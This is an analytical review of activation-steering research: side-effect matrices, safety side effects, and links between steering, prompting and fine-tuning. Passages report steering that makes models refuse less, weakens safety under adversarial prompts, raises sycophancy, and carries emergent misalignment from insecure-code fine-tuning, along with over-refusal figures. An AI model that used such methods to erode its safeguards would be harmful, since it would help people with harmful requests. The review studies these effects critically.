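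Crowding out the text explains the final collapse better than it explains earlier damage. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Chong Yong Ong and colleagues looked for the strongest steering that left the text intact, which they defined as perplexity no more than 20% above normal and limited repetition. On Qwen2.5-7B, the added vector could be 30 to 80% as long as the average stream, depending on the behaviour. On Gemma-3-4B the limit was 6% at most, which is far too little to crowd out the text. A more likely cause of the damage in Gemma is that the added vector moves the stream outside the range later layers were trained on, so their corrections become unreliable.

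### Sixty-seven behaviours measured against each other

Below those limits the text stays fluent, and the side effects are changes in behaviour. Ong and colleagues measured these changes for 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, showing empathy, adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer. They counted a vector as working only if it changed its target behaviour in the intended direction.

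The test prompts came from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can change only where it has an occasion to appear. For each of 96 prompts, the researchers generated four answers at each of five strengths. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each prompt they fitted a straight line through the scores, and the average slope became one entry in a table:

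M(A, B) = average change in behaviour B per unit of strength when steering A

They call this table the cross-effect matrix. Each row shows everything that one vector does, and filling it took about 128,000 answers per model.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects, share of those tested | 33% | 49% | 50% |
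| Median size of a significant side effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs that affect each other in opposite directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |

On average, each vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. Most of the changes were small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of usable strengths, but a few were large. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative (how much it volunteers unasked) by 1.09 points. The number of other behaviours affected also varied greatly between vectors. On the same model, the initiative vector affected 36 and the vector for detecting harmful intent affected nine.

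Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the side effects depend on the vector's direction, not just its size. But the control covered only six entries of the matrix, with one random seed. The result also seems at odds with *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) by Anton Korznikov and colleagues, which, according to Cao and colleagues, found that random vectors can weaken refusals. Both results could hold, since a small change is enough to make a model comply with a request if it is already close to complying.

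The judge is another weak point. A second model from a different family ranked the answers almost exactly as the judge did, but when one author rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, their agreement with the judge met the target set in advance on only four.

### One pattern behind most of the change

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. Initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation are at one end, and short answers and punchy writing are at the other. Almost any vector tends to make the model either more expansive or terser, and dozens of other scores change along with that. The matrix behaves as if it had about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 after the researchers shuffled its entries.

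The pattern in the side effects seems to come mainly from what steering does to the model, rather than from the judge scoring long answers higher on many scales at once. If the judge were causing it, the same pattern should dominate the scores of unsteered answers, but the main pattern in those scores explains only 9 to 10% of the variance. Differences in length account for at most 19% of the variance in side effects.

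About half of the significant side effects are due more to something other than the expansive-or-terse pattern. In the safety behaviours, the pattern accounts for most of the change on Qwen but less than half on the two Gemma models. A developer who keeps answer length constant would therefore remove some side effects on Qwen's refusals, but might see little benefit on Gemma's.

### Why similar vectors can have opposite effects

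Before steering, researchers often check whether a new vector resembles the vector for something they want to protect, such as refusal. They usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is the same from A to B as from B to A. Side effects don't have this symmetry. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% did so in opposite directions. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

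Two invented vectors show how this can happen. Let the first number stand for detail and the second for tentativeness:

thoroughness vector = (1, 0)

uncertainty vector = (0.6, 0.8)

Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Now suppose that the later layers produce thorough answers according to detail minus tentativeness, and disclose uncertainty according to detail plus tentativeness. The effects are then:

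| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 = +1 |
| Uncertainty | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.6 + 0.8 = +1.4 |

Each vector strengthens its own behaviour. The first vector also strengthens the second behaviour, but the second vector weakens the first behaviour. The vectors' similarity of 0.6 suggests that both side effects should be positive, which is wrong for the second vector. Similarity compares the two vectors added to the model, whereas a side effect depends on one added vector and on how the later layers produce the other behaviour.

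In the measured matrices, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A vector's similarity to the refusal vector did not predict its effect on refusals. The correlation was slightly negative on all three models, so low similarity does not mean that a vector is safe.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast the matrix from ordinary answers alone. Their method has three steps:

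1. Record the stream at the layer where steering would enter and at a layer four or five further on, while the model writes 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later stream from the earlier one, and for each behaviour B fit a probe r(B), a direction that predicts the judge's score from the later stream.
3. For a new vector v(A), calculate

forecast effect of A on B = r(B) · W v(A)

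W estimates how the intervening layers change the vector, and the probe estimates how much of B the resulting vector contains. The method uses a steering vector for A and a probe for B, so swapping A and B can change the answer. In the invented example, with W leaving vectors unchanged, the method gives +1 in one order and −0.2 in the other.

The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose measured effects they had held back. For the 10% of effects flagged as largest, its predictions of direction were correct 68% of the time on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common direction was correct 50 to 58% of the time.

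Cosine similarity did nearly as well on the effects that it flagged itself, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences could be due to chance. Because it is symmetric, it predicts the same direction for both effects in a pair, so when two behaviours affect each other in opposite directions, it still gets one of the two right. If 18 to 26% of pairs are like that, symmetry lowers its accuracy by only 9 to 13 percentage points. Its accuracy is further below 100% than that, so most of its errors have some other cause.

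The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new vector from most positive to most negative. Its average rank correlation with the measured order was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Repeating the measurement would give a correlation of about 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecast could still improve a lot. Most of the shortfall comes from the probes, which the researchers fitted to normal text and may be inaccurate on a steered stream.

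Some behaviours, such as initiative, change easily whichever vector a developer adds. The affected behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour explained only 5 to 15%. A list of easily changed behaviours therefore identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, but making the list requires steering the model first.

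### Side effects on safety

Only ten or so of the 67 behaviours concern safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, cover that area with 18 existing datasets in nine groups, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour and moral judgement. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods, aiming to reduce refusals (as a test of robustness), two kinds of hallucination or two kinds of bias. After each change they measured everything else:

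side effect = √(average of the squared changes on all other datasets)

Squaring the changes makes improvements raise the result, just as losses do. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the result is 10, whereas SteerScope's composite would be zero.

Reasoning barely changed, with average side effects below 2 points whatever the target. Social behaviour and normative judgement (moral choices and political opinions) changed the most, by more than 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. Steering a model to refuse less also made it more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%.

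Steering for the same target could also have opposite side effects on different models. Reducing one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the experiments, hallucination steering produced political shifts from 25% rightwards to 28% leftwards. Side effects also varied by steering method. Two methods reduced unsupported claims on Llama about equally well, but one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while the other increased them. Side effects therefore depend on the particular vector and model, and a safety test of one vector is weak evidence about another with the same purpose.

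In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues discarded any vector that changed next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions too much, measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, steering reduced refusals and hallucination more effectively, but side effects often more than doubled. Steering only on relevant inputs gave a better balance between effectiveness and side effects in most cases, but did not remove the side effects.

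Bias steering had little effect in any setting, closing less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score. One reason may be that scores were already high before steering. Another may be that steering against social bias works differently in fine-tuned models. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) found that it suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. This difference did not show in an overall bias score. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes a model's activations point in more similar directions, so one vector affects more of them. A vector tested on a base model may therefore behave differently in the chat version.

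### Three kinds of specificity

A test can also miss side effects in the behaviour it measures if its questions are too ordinary. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds to expose this problem. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays intact. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays intact in unusual or adversarial conditions.

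Goyal and Daumé's main case is over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The target behaviour is answering more of these requests, and the related behaviour is continuing to refuse harmful ones. They tested five steering methods on four models, and included refusals of harmful requests in the examples used to build the vectors to preserve those refusals. The table shows the results for the difference-of-means method before and after steering. The two safety columns show how harmless the answers to harmful requests were, as scored from 0 to 1 by an automatic classifier.

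| Model | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge test | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

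Steering made Llama-3.1-8B answer more harmless requests. The model still refused nearly all plainly harmful ones, but its safety score under adversarial prompts fell by half. Partial orthogonalisation, a method that removes from the vector whatever overlaps with genuine refusal, had smaller side effects on the ordinary tests. Knowledge fell by 0.01 and safety on plain harmful requests by 0.03, but safety under adversarial prompts still fell from 0.55 to 0.30.

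The constant push described earlier offers a simple explanation. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero. A plainly harmful request scores 5, a harmless one that sounds dangerous scores 1.5, and a disguised harmful one scores 1. Steering subtracts 2 from each. The harmless request drops below zero, as the developer wanted, and the plainly harmful one stays above zero at 3. But the disguised harmful request also drops below zero, so the model no longer refuses it. Goyal and Daumé looked at activations in one layer of the Qwen model and found that disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless ones. This supports the explanation, though they plotted only the two main directions in that layer.

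The same weakness appeared with a target unrelated to refusal. Steering made models rely more on a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models still answered well without any document, but they were wrong more often when the document was irrelevant or misleading. The vector seems to have increased their reliance on supplied documents of every kind.

Goyal and Daumé compared steering only with the unchanged model, so their results don't show that steering is worse than prompting or fine-tuning in this respect. Prompting a model to refuse less often might weaken the same defence.

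### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

Cao and colleagues report that steering can also cause emergent misalignment, the broadest side effect described in earlier sections. They fine-tuned six open models on the insecure-code dataset, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same coding prompts, and averaged the difference between their activations. They added this average to the original model's activations at two to four middle layers, with a strength of 3. They applied the vector only while the model processed the prompt and its first three new tokens. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

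| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

Steering produced a higher rate than fine-tuning on all six models, and again on a second set of 300 requests. The steered models also included less irrelevant code in their answers. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe emergent misalignment than the fine-tuning it was derived from.

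That conclusion needs several qualifications. First, both sets consist of openly harmful requests, so a high score shows that the model refuses less often, not that it gives harmful answers to innocent questions. The results are strong evidence that a vector built from coding prompts weakens refusals in many areas, from fraud to malware, but weaker evidence of a general change in the model's character.

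The comparison of rates is also uneven, because a strength of 3 pushes the model three times as far as fine-tuning moved it on average, and does so at several layers in a row. On Llama3.1-8B, fine-tuning had no harmful effect on this test, and only the amplified difference did. When Cao and colleagues used a strength of 1 on Qwen3.5-27B, at a different set of layers, one answer in 313 was harmful, against 62 (19.8%) from the fine-tuned model. Even at strength 3, it is uncertain whether steering makes that model harmful more often than fine-tuning does. The steered rate of 23.3% is a difference of 11 answers, and a separate comparison of layers, apparently with the same settings, gave 33.5%.

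A steering vector's effect depends on the model it comes from. In a control, Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests, but steering with the vector from that model produced none, and all the answers were coherent. This may be because secure-code training changed the activations less. The researchers did not scale the vectors to equal length, so a smaller change would mean weaker steering at the same nominal strength.

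The breadth of the harm may come from fine-tuning rather than steering. The coding prompts were narrow, but the vector records whatever fine-tuning changed in how the model processes them. If fine-tuning had already changed the model broadly, as the evidence on narrow training suggests, the vector would carry that broad change into the original model. The experiment would then show that a constant vector can transmit broad harm, but not that steering makes a narrow change broad.

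According to Cao and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues found limited spread from one domain to another with the vectors they tested. Those were random vectors and sparse-autoencoder features, neither of which comes from a misaligned model, and this could account for the disagreement. But Cao and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan, who optimised a vector to make a model write vulnerable code, without fine-tuning the model first. The vector still led to harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Optimising a vector is itself a form of training, though, and may favour a broad solution for the same reason that fine-tuning does. A cleaner test would be to take an unmodified model, build a difference-of-means vector from secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests, and ask the model innocent questions.

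### Do unrelated concepts share directions?

Siu and colleagues hypothesise that side effects arise from superposition, but their experiments did not test this. Superposition is the idea that a model represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles. For example, three concepts might share a plane, with 120 degrees between each pair. Adding one unit of the first then changes each of the other two by cos 120°, or −0.5, even if the concepts are unrelated. With thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller, but they don't disappear.

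Accidental overlap between concepts would explain why steering a model to hallucinate less also shifts its political opinions. It would also explain why the direction of the shift differs between models, since each model would arrange its concepts differently. It fits the cross-effect matrix less well, because accidental overlaps should produce a scatter of unrelated effects, and most of the variation in the matrix follows one intelligible pattern, from terse to expansive.

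Recent work on individual neurons has also weakened the case for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the best-known examples of superposition were misread. Cammarata estimates that, when positive and negative activity are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A neuron's seemingly arbitrary mixture of responses often grew out of a single concept. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

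*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reports a compatible result from looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the same name, John, for two unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

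*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that a model needs only a small share of them for any one token. Not everyone accepts that this makes networks simple. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

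Steering vectors could still have side effects even if every neuron had a single clear function. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, each adding its own fixed vector to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their outputs must overlap whether or not each neuron is easy to interpret. Even if no concepts shared a direction, a difference-of-means vector would still combine the outputs of many neurons, including those for any trait that consistently accompanies the target in the training pairs, as curtness can accompany frankness.

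Side effects between related behaviours, such as initiative and giving examples, probably need no further explanation. Accidental overlap may still explain the stranger ones, such as the political shifts. The output vectors of single neurons could help distinguish the two explanations, since Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do. If a vector from one well-understood neuron shifted the model's political opinions as much as a difference-of-means vector with the same target, a mixture of traits in the training pairs could not be the cause.

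## What the three methods have in common inside the model

Prompts, weight changes and steering vectors all alter the residual stream, so researchers have tried to describe them with the same mathematics. If the methods are versions of one operation, differences in their side effects should come mainly from how people use them, such as the training data they choose or how strongly they steer. Otherwise, some side effects come from the method itself.

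### Examples as evidence for a concept

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's answers as an inference about a hidden concept, for example that the speaker is a psychopath. The model starts with some odds in favour of the concept, and examples in the prompt are evidence that changes them. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the full formula has one more term for steering:

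log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds))

The second line is the sigmoid function, which turns log odds of zero into a probability of 50%. The symbols in the first line are:

- N is the number of examples in the prompt.
- b is the log odds with no examples and no steering. It is negative for behaviour that the model rarely shows.
- m is the steering strength (the α in h + αv), and a is the change in log odds for each unit of it.
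- γ is the weight of the first example.
- α is a different quantity here, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each further example count for less. If it were 0, every example would count equally.

The steering term doesn't depend on the text, because the vector is fixed. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe steering as a change in the model's prior, meaning its odds before any evidence.

Suppose that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the examples contribute the square root of N. The table shows the probability of the behaviour:

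| Examples | No steering | a·m = 2 | a·m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 64 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

Without steering, the probability reaches 50% at 36 examples. It reaches 50% at 16 examples when steering adds 2 to the log odds, and at 4 examples when steering adds 4. The effect of the same amount of steering also depends on the number of examples. Adding 2 raises the probability by less than two percentage points with no examples, but by 38 points with 16 examples.

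### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that models rarely adopt, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the strength of a difference-of-means vector, then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α. On steering strengths not used in the fitting, the predictions for Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The predicted tipping points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

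Most of the evidence comes from two-way concepts, yes-or-no answers and models of about 8 billion parameters. The formula did well in one test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.98) and one on a task with three possible labels (0.96). It did worse on personas that the model already tended to adopt, such as an interest in science (0.87). On phi-4-mini, a smaller model, steering had no clear effect.

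The formula holds only for moderate steering. At very high strengths, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, the rate expected from random answers, even after many examples. This fits the loss of coherence seen in other experiments.

A good fit also doesn't show that steering changes a prior. Because the formula is a sum, the predictions would be the same if steering acted as extra evidence. It doesn't show that examples and steering leave the model in the same state when they produce the same probability, either. The questions were all about the target persona, so two models could match on them and still differ in other ways. For example, in the Voldemort experiments, a deeper persona did not always come with more drift in values.

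### From a weight change to an activation shift

Bigelow and colleagues' formula leaves out fine-tuning, but a line of algebra connects fine-tuning to steering. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. After fine-tuning, the result is

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

Fine-tuning a weight matrix W changes its output for an input x from Wx to Wx + ΔWx, where ΔW is the change in the weights. Adding a steering vector v at the same point gives Wx + v. Fine-tuning therefore acts like a steering vector, ΔWx, that depends on the input, whereas an ordinary steering vector is fixed.

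The simplest case is a change of rank one, ΔW = u wᵀ, as in the rank-1 adapters described earlier. The shift is then

ΔWx = (w·x)u

The vector w determines which inputs the model shifts in the direction u. Suppose w·x is 2 for questions about medicine, the intended target, and 0 for everything else. Fine-tuning then shifts medical questions by 2u and does not shift the others. A fixed vector can match this on medical questions only by shifting every other question by 2u as well. If half of all questions are medical, the best compromise is the average shift, u, which is too weak for medical questions and too strong for the others.

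Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn fine-tuned weights into steering vectors by taking this kind of average. They calculate how each layer's activations begin to change as the weight change is switched on, then average the result over a sample of prompts. Two kinds of error follow, and they give an upper limit for each:

error from ignoring curvature ≤ ½ × curvature × strength²

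average squared error from ignoring the input ≤ L²Q² ÷ 2

Curvature measures how far the activations depart from a straight line as the strength increases. Halving the strength cuts the first limit to a quarter if the curvature stays the same, because the limit depends on the square of the strength. L is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample, and Q is the most the shift can change per unit of change in the input.

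The medical example has no curvature because the shift is exactly proportional to the strength, although later layers would add some. If u and w have length 1 and the inputs differ only along w, then L = 2 and Q = 1, so the second limit is 2, while the actual average squared error is 1. This error comes entirely from the difference between medical and other questions, which also makes the weight change selective. A fixed vector can copy a weight change accurately only if the weight change has much the same effect on all inputs.

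Kunda and colleagues measured the loss on three styles of answer: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, exaggerated language. For each style, they trained a LoRA and derived fixed vectors from it for every layer. In each cell, the first number is the share of answers in the requested style with the LoRA weights, and the second is the share with the fixed vectors.

| Model | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language |
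|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.8% → 69.8% | 98.5% → 89.2% | 87.0% → 70.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.5% → 0.3% | 91.2% → 64.1% | 61.3% → 33.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 62.3% → 0.3% | 93.2% → 55.9% | 50.0% → 45.0% |

On Mistral and Gemma, the analogies disappeared almost completely. A fixed vector may be unable to produce analogies, because an analogy has to be built around the question, while bullet points look similar whatever the topic. But that doesn't explain why Qwen kept most of its analogies. The figures also include answers for which Kunda and colleagues requested two or three styles at once, so some of the loss may come from combining vectors.

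### When steering can replace fine-tuning

Steering doesn't have to use a fixed vector. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when an activation change can reproduce fine-tuning. Their analysis requires four conditions:

1. The changes are small, because the algebra ignores terms that grow with the square of the change.
2. Steering acts after the whole layer, once the attention and feed-forward parts have both added their results to the residual stream.
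3. Steering acts at every layer.
4. The shift can depend on the input.

The second condition matters because fine-tuning also changes the last matrix of the feed-forward part, and a shift in that part's input cannot fully reproduce that change. Steering only the feed-forward output would miss changes in attention. In a small Llama model, the feed-forward output had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the whole layer's output.

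Adila and colleagues then trained small input-dependent adapters that met these conditions, on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across six tests of reasoning, mathematics and long sequences, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. When they instead trained a single fixed vector for each layer, the average was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. Fixed vectors therefore produced most of the improvement that fine-tuning did, although Qwen3-4B lost 11.8 points on ListOps, a test with long nested calculations. These scores all measure the trained task, and Adila and colleagues did not study side effects in any depth, so two methods with equal accuracy here could still differ in the breadth of their side effects.

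In one experiment, researchers trained a LoRA and a steering adapter together in the same model. Early in training, both learned nearly the same directions, until the researchers added a constraint that kept those directions apart. If this also happens when the two are trained separately, many side effects would come from what the training data reward rather than from the choice between changing weights and changing activations.

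### A prompt as steering that varies from token to token

A prompt can be written as a weight change too. Suppose that the prompt, through attention, changes the vector entering a feed-forward matrix W from x to x + d. The output is then Wx + Wd. The model would give the same output without the prompt if W changed by

ΔW = (Wd)xᵀ ÷ (x·x)

because multiplying this ΔW by x gives exactly Wd. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a more general version for the kind of layer used in Gemma models.

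The equivalence is exact, but prompts and fine-tuning can still have different side effects. With a prompt, x and d differ from token to token, so each token needs its own ΔW, and these changes disappear when the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning uses a single ΔW, which has to work for every token in the training data and then applies to every token the model processes.

Heyman and Vandeputte observed that prompts had an uneven effect. For sycophancy, the effect was consistently stronger at sentence markers and at points where the reply could have gone either way, such as just before agreeing or disagreeing.

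Their steering method, A-PSR in the earlier comparisons, imitates this by computing its strength from the current activation h:

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Apart from the threshold, this is the same as the rank-one weight change, with w determining where it acts and the steering vector v giving the direction. Heyman and Vandeputte trained w, b and v to reproduce the activations of the prompted model.

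On Llama-3.2-3B, from the tenth layer onwards, the imitation produced activations closer to the original prompt's than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. A fixed vector added at one layer left that layer's activations further from the original prompt's than no steering did. In later layers, the vector's effect began to resemble the prompt's, so the rest of the model partly corrects for the fixed addition.

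Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether variable strength reduces damage. They adjusted each steering method until its answers were as coherent as those from a prompt, then measured how strongly the answers showed three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The table gives the average trait score out of 100. All the trained methods learned from the same prompted answers.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
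|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained variable strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained variable strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength from token to token raised the trait score by 9 to 25 points at one layer, with no extra loss of coherence, but made little difference when steering at all layers. Much of the weakness of ordinary steering therefore seems to come from using an untrained vector at a single layer, rather than from adding the same vector to every token.

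One direction per layer isn't always enough to replace a prompt. Gemma-2-9B followed formatting instructions 85.7% of the time with a prompt and at most 71.9% of the time with variable-strength steering. For several types of instruction, training hardly brought the activations closer to those of the prompted model. Some instructions also contained details, such as the number of sections to write, that a single vector for the whole instruction type can't specify.

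Steering can also vary over time without a learned rule. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes prefix steering, which acts on the last token of the input and sometimes the next few positions, and then stops.

### Separating preference from usefulness

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the target trait and the quality of the answer separately for fine-tuning, LoRA and steering. They write two answers to the same question, one with the target trait and one with its opposite, and record the probability that the model gives to each:

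preference = log(P₊ ÷ P₋)

usefulness = log((P₊ + P₋) ÷ (1 − P₊ − P₋))

P₊ is the probability of the answer with the trait, and P₋ is the probability of the opposite answer. Suppose that steering changes P₊ from 0.10 to 0.12 and P₋ from 0.30 to 0.04. Preference rises from −1.10 to 1.10, a large shift towards the trait. Usefulness falls from −0.41 to −1.66 because the combined probability of the two sensible answers drops from 0.40 to 0.16. Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but the calculation is the same.

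Xu and colleagues trained each of the three kinds of change at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, then multiplied it by a strength m. For all three, preference first rose nearly linearly with m, then levelled off. Usefulness was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from 0 in either direction.

They explain both curves with a factor D(m), which represents how well later layers can still process the altered activations:

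preference = (slope × m + starting value) × D(m) + constant

usefulness = starting value × D(m) + constant

For example, suppose D(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + m²/4), the slope is 1, and preference has a starting value of 0. At m = 1, 2 and 4, D is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and preference, leaving out the constant, is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Usefulness falls with each increase in strength, while preference rises and then falls, so doubling the strength from 2 to 4 makes the trait weaker.

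The curves fitted the measurements closely, with an average R² of at least 0.94 for every method (1 is a perfect fit). However, the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, enough to fit many smooth shapes. The close fit is therefore stronger evidence for the common shape than for the explanation that strong changes push activations out of the region where training usually keeps them.

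With the same supervised training, the methods also performed similarly. The table gives the AxBench overall score, from 0 to 2, on ten concepts:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 1.055 | 0.995 |
| Trained vector | 1.449 | 1.580 |
| LoRA | 1.519 | 1.318 |
| Fine-tuned weight matrix | 1.454 | 1.129 |

The trained vector did about as well as the two weight changes on Gemma and better on Qwen. This is further evidence that ordinary steering scores low largely because of how people find the vector. The weight changes were limited to one layer, though, so the result doesn't cover fine-tuning of the whole model.

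Xu and colleagues' measure of usefulness covers only whether the model answers the question coherently, so a model could become more sycophantic or more willing to help with fraud and still keep a perfect score. The measure can also penalize a harmless change, because a good answer that resembles neither of the two prepared answers lowers the score.

### What follows for breadth

The Bayesian formula describes one concept at a time and assumes that the directions for different concepts are nearly at right angles, which would leave almost no side effects. The measurements of 67 behaviours show that real vectors affect other behaviours too, so the formula needs a second set of log odds for each of those behaviours. Suppose that a vector adds 2 to the log odds of two behaviours it was not built for. If one starts at −6, its probability rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, a change most tests would miss,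 while the probability of one that starts at −1 rises from 27% to 73%.

This would explain why some behaviours, such as initiative, change under almost any vector, and why disguised harmful requests get through when plainly harmful ones don't. It is an inference, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula only to target behaviours. They confirmed that the effects of examples and steering add up for the same persona, so a developer who steers towards a trait should expect to need fewer examples to bring it out fully.

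The algebra of weight changes also leads to the prediction that fine-tuning can have narrower effects than a fixed vector when the target applies only to some inputs. None of the comparisons above tests this properly. Xu and colleagues' AxBench task requires the concept in every answer, so selectivity gives a method no advantage. A better test would train a vector and a LoRA to change answers on one topic, match their effects on that topic, and measure how much each changes answers on other topics.

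Even if fine-tuning can be selective, training need not make it so. For a single matrix, one training step on an input x changes the weights by

ΔW = (correction to the output) × xᵀ

The row w that determines where the change applies is therefore the training input itself, including any features it shares with other topics. Training over many steps and layers is more complicated, but this result fits the tendency of training towards the general solution, described earlier.

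On this account, the spread should depend on how much the training inputs resemble other inputs. Two earlier results fit this prediction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, answers became less harmful as test questions became less similar to the training data. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments without a penalty, insecure code caused far less misalignment outside its own field than within it, while bad legal advice caused similar rates in both. Legal advice looks much more like ordinary conversation than code does. Neither experiment measured w directly, so the link to the algebra is an inference.

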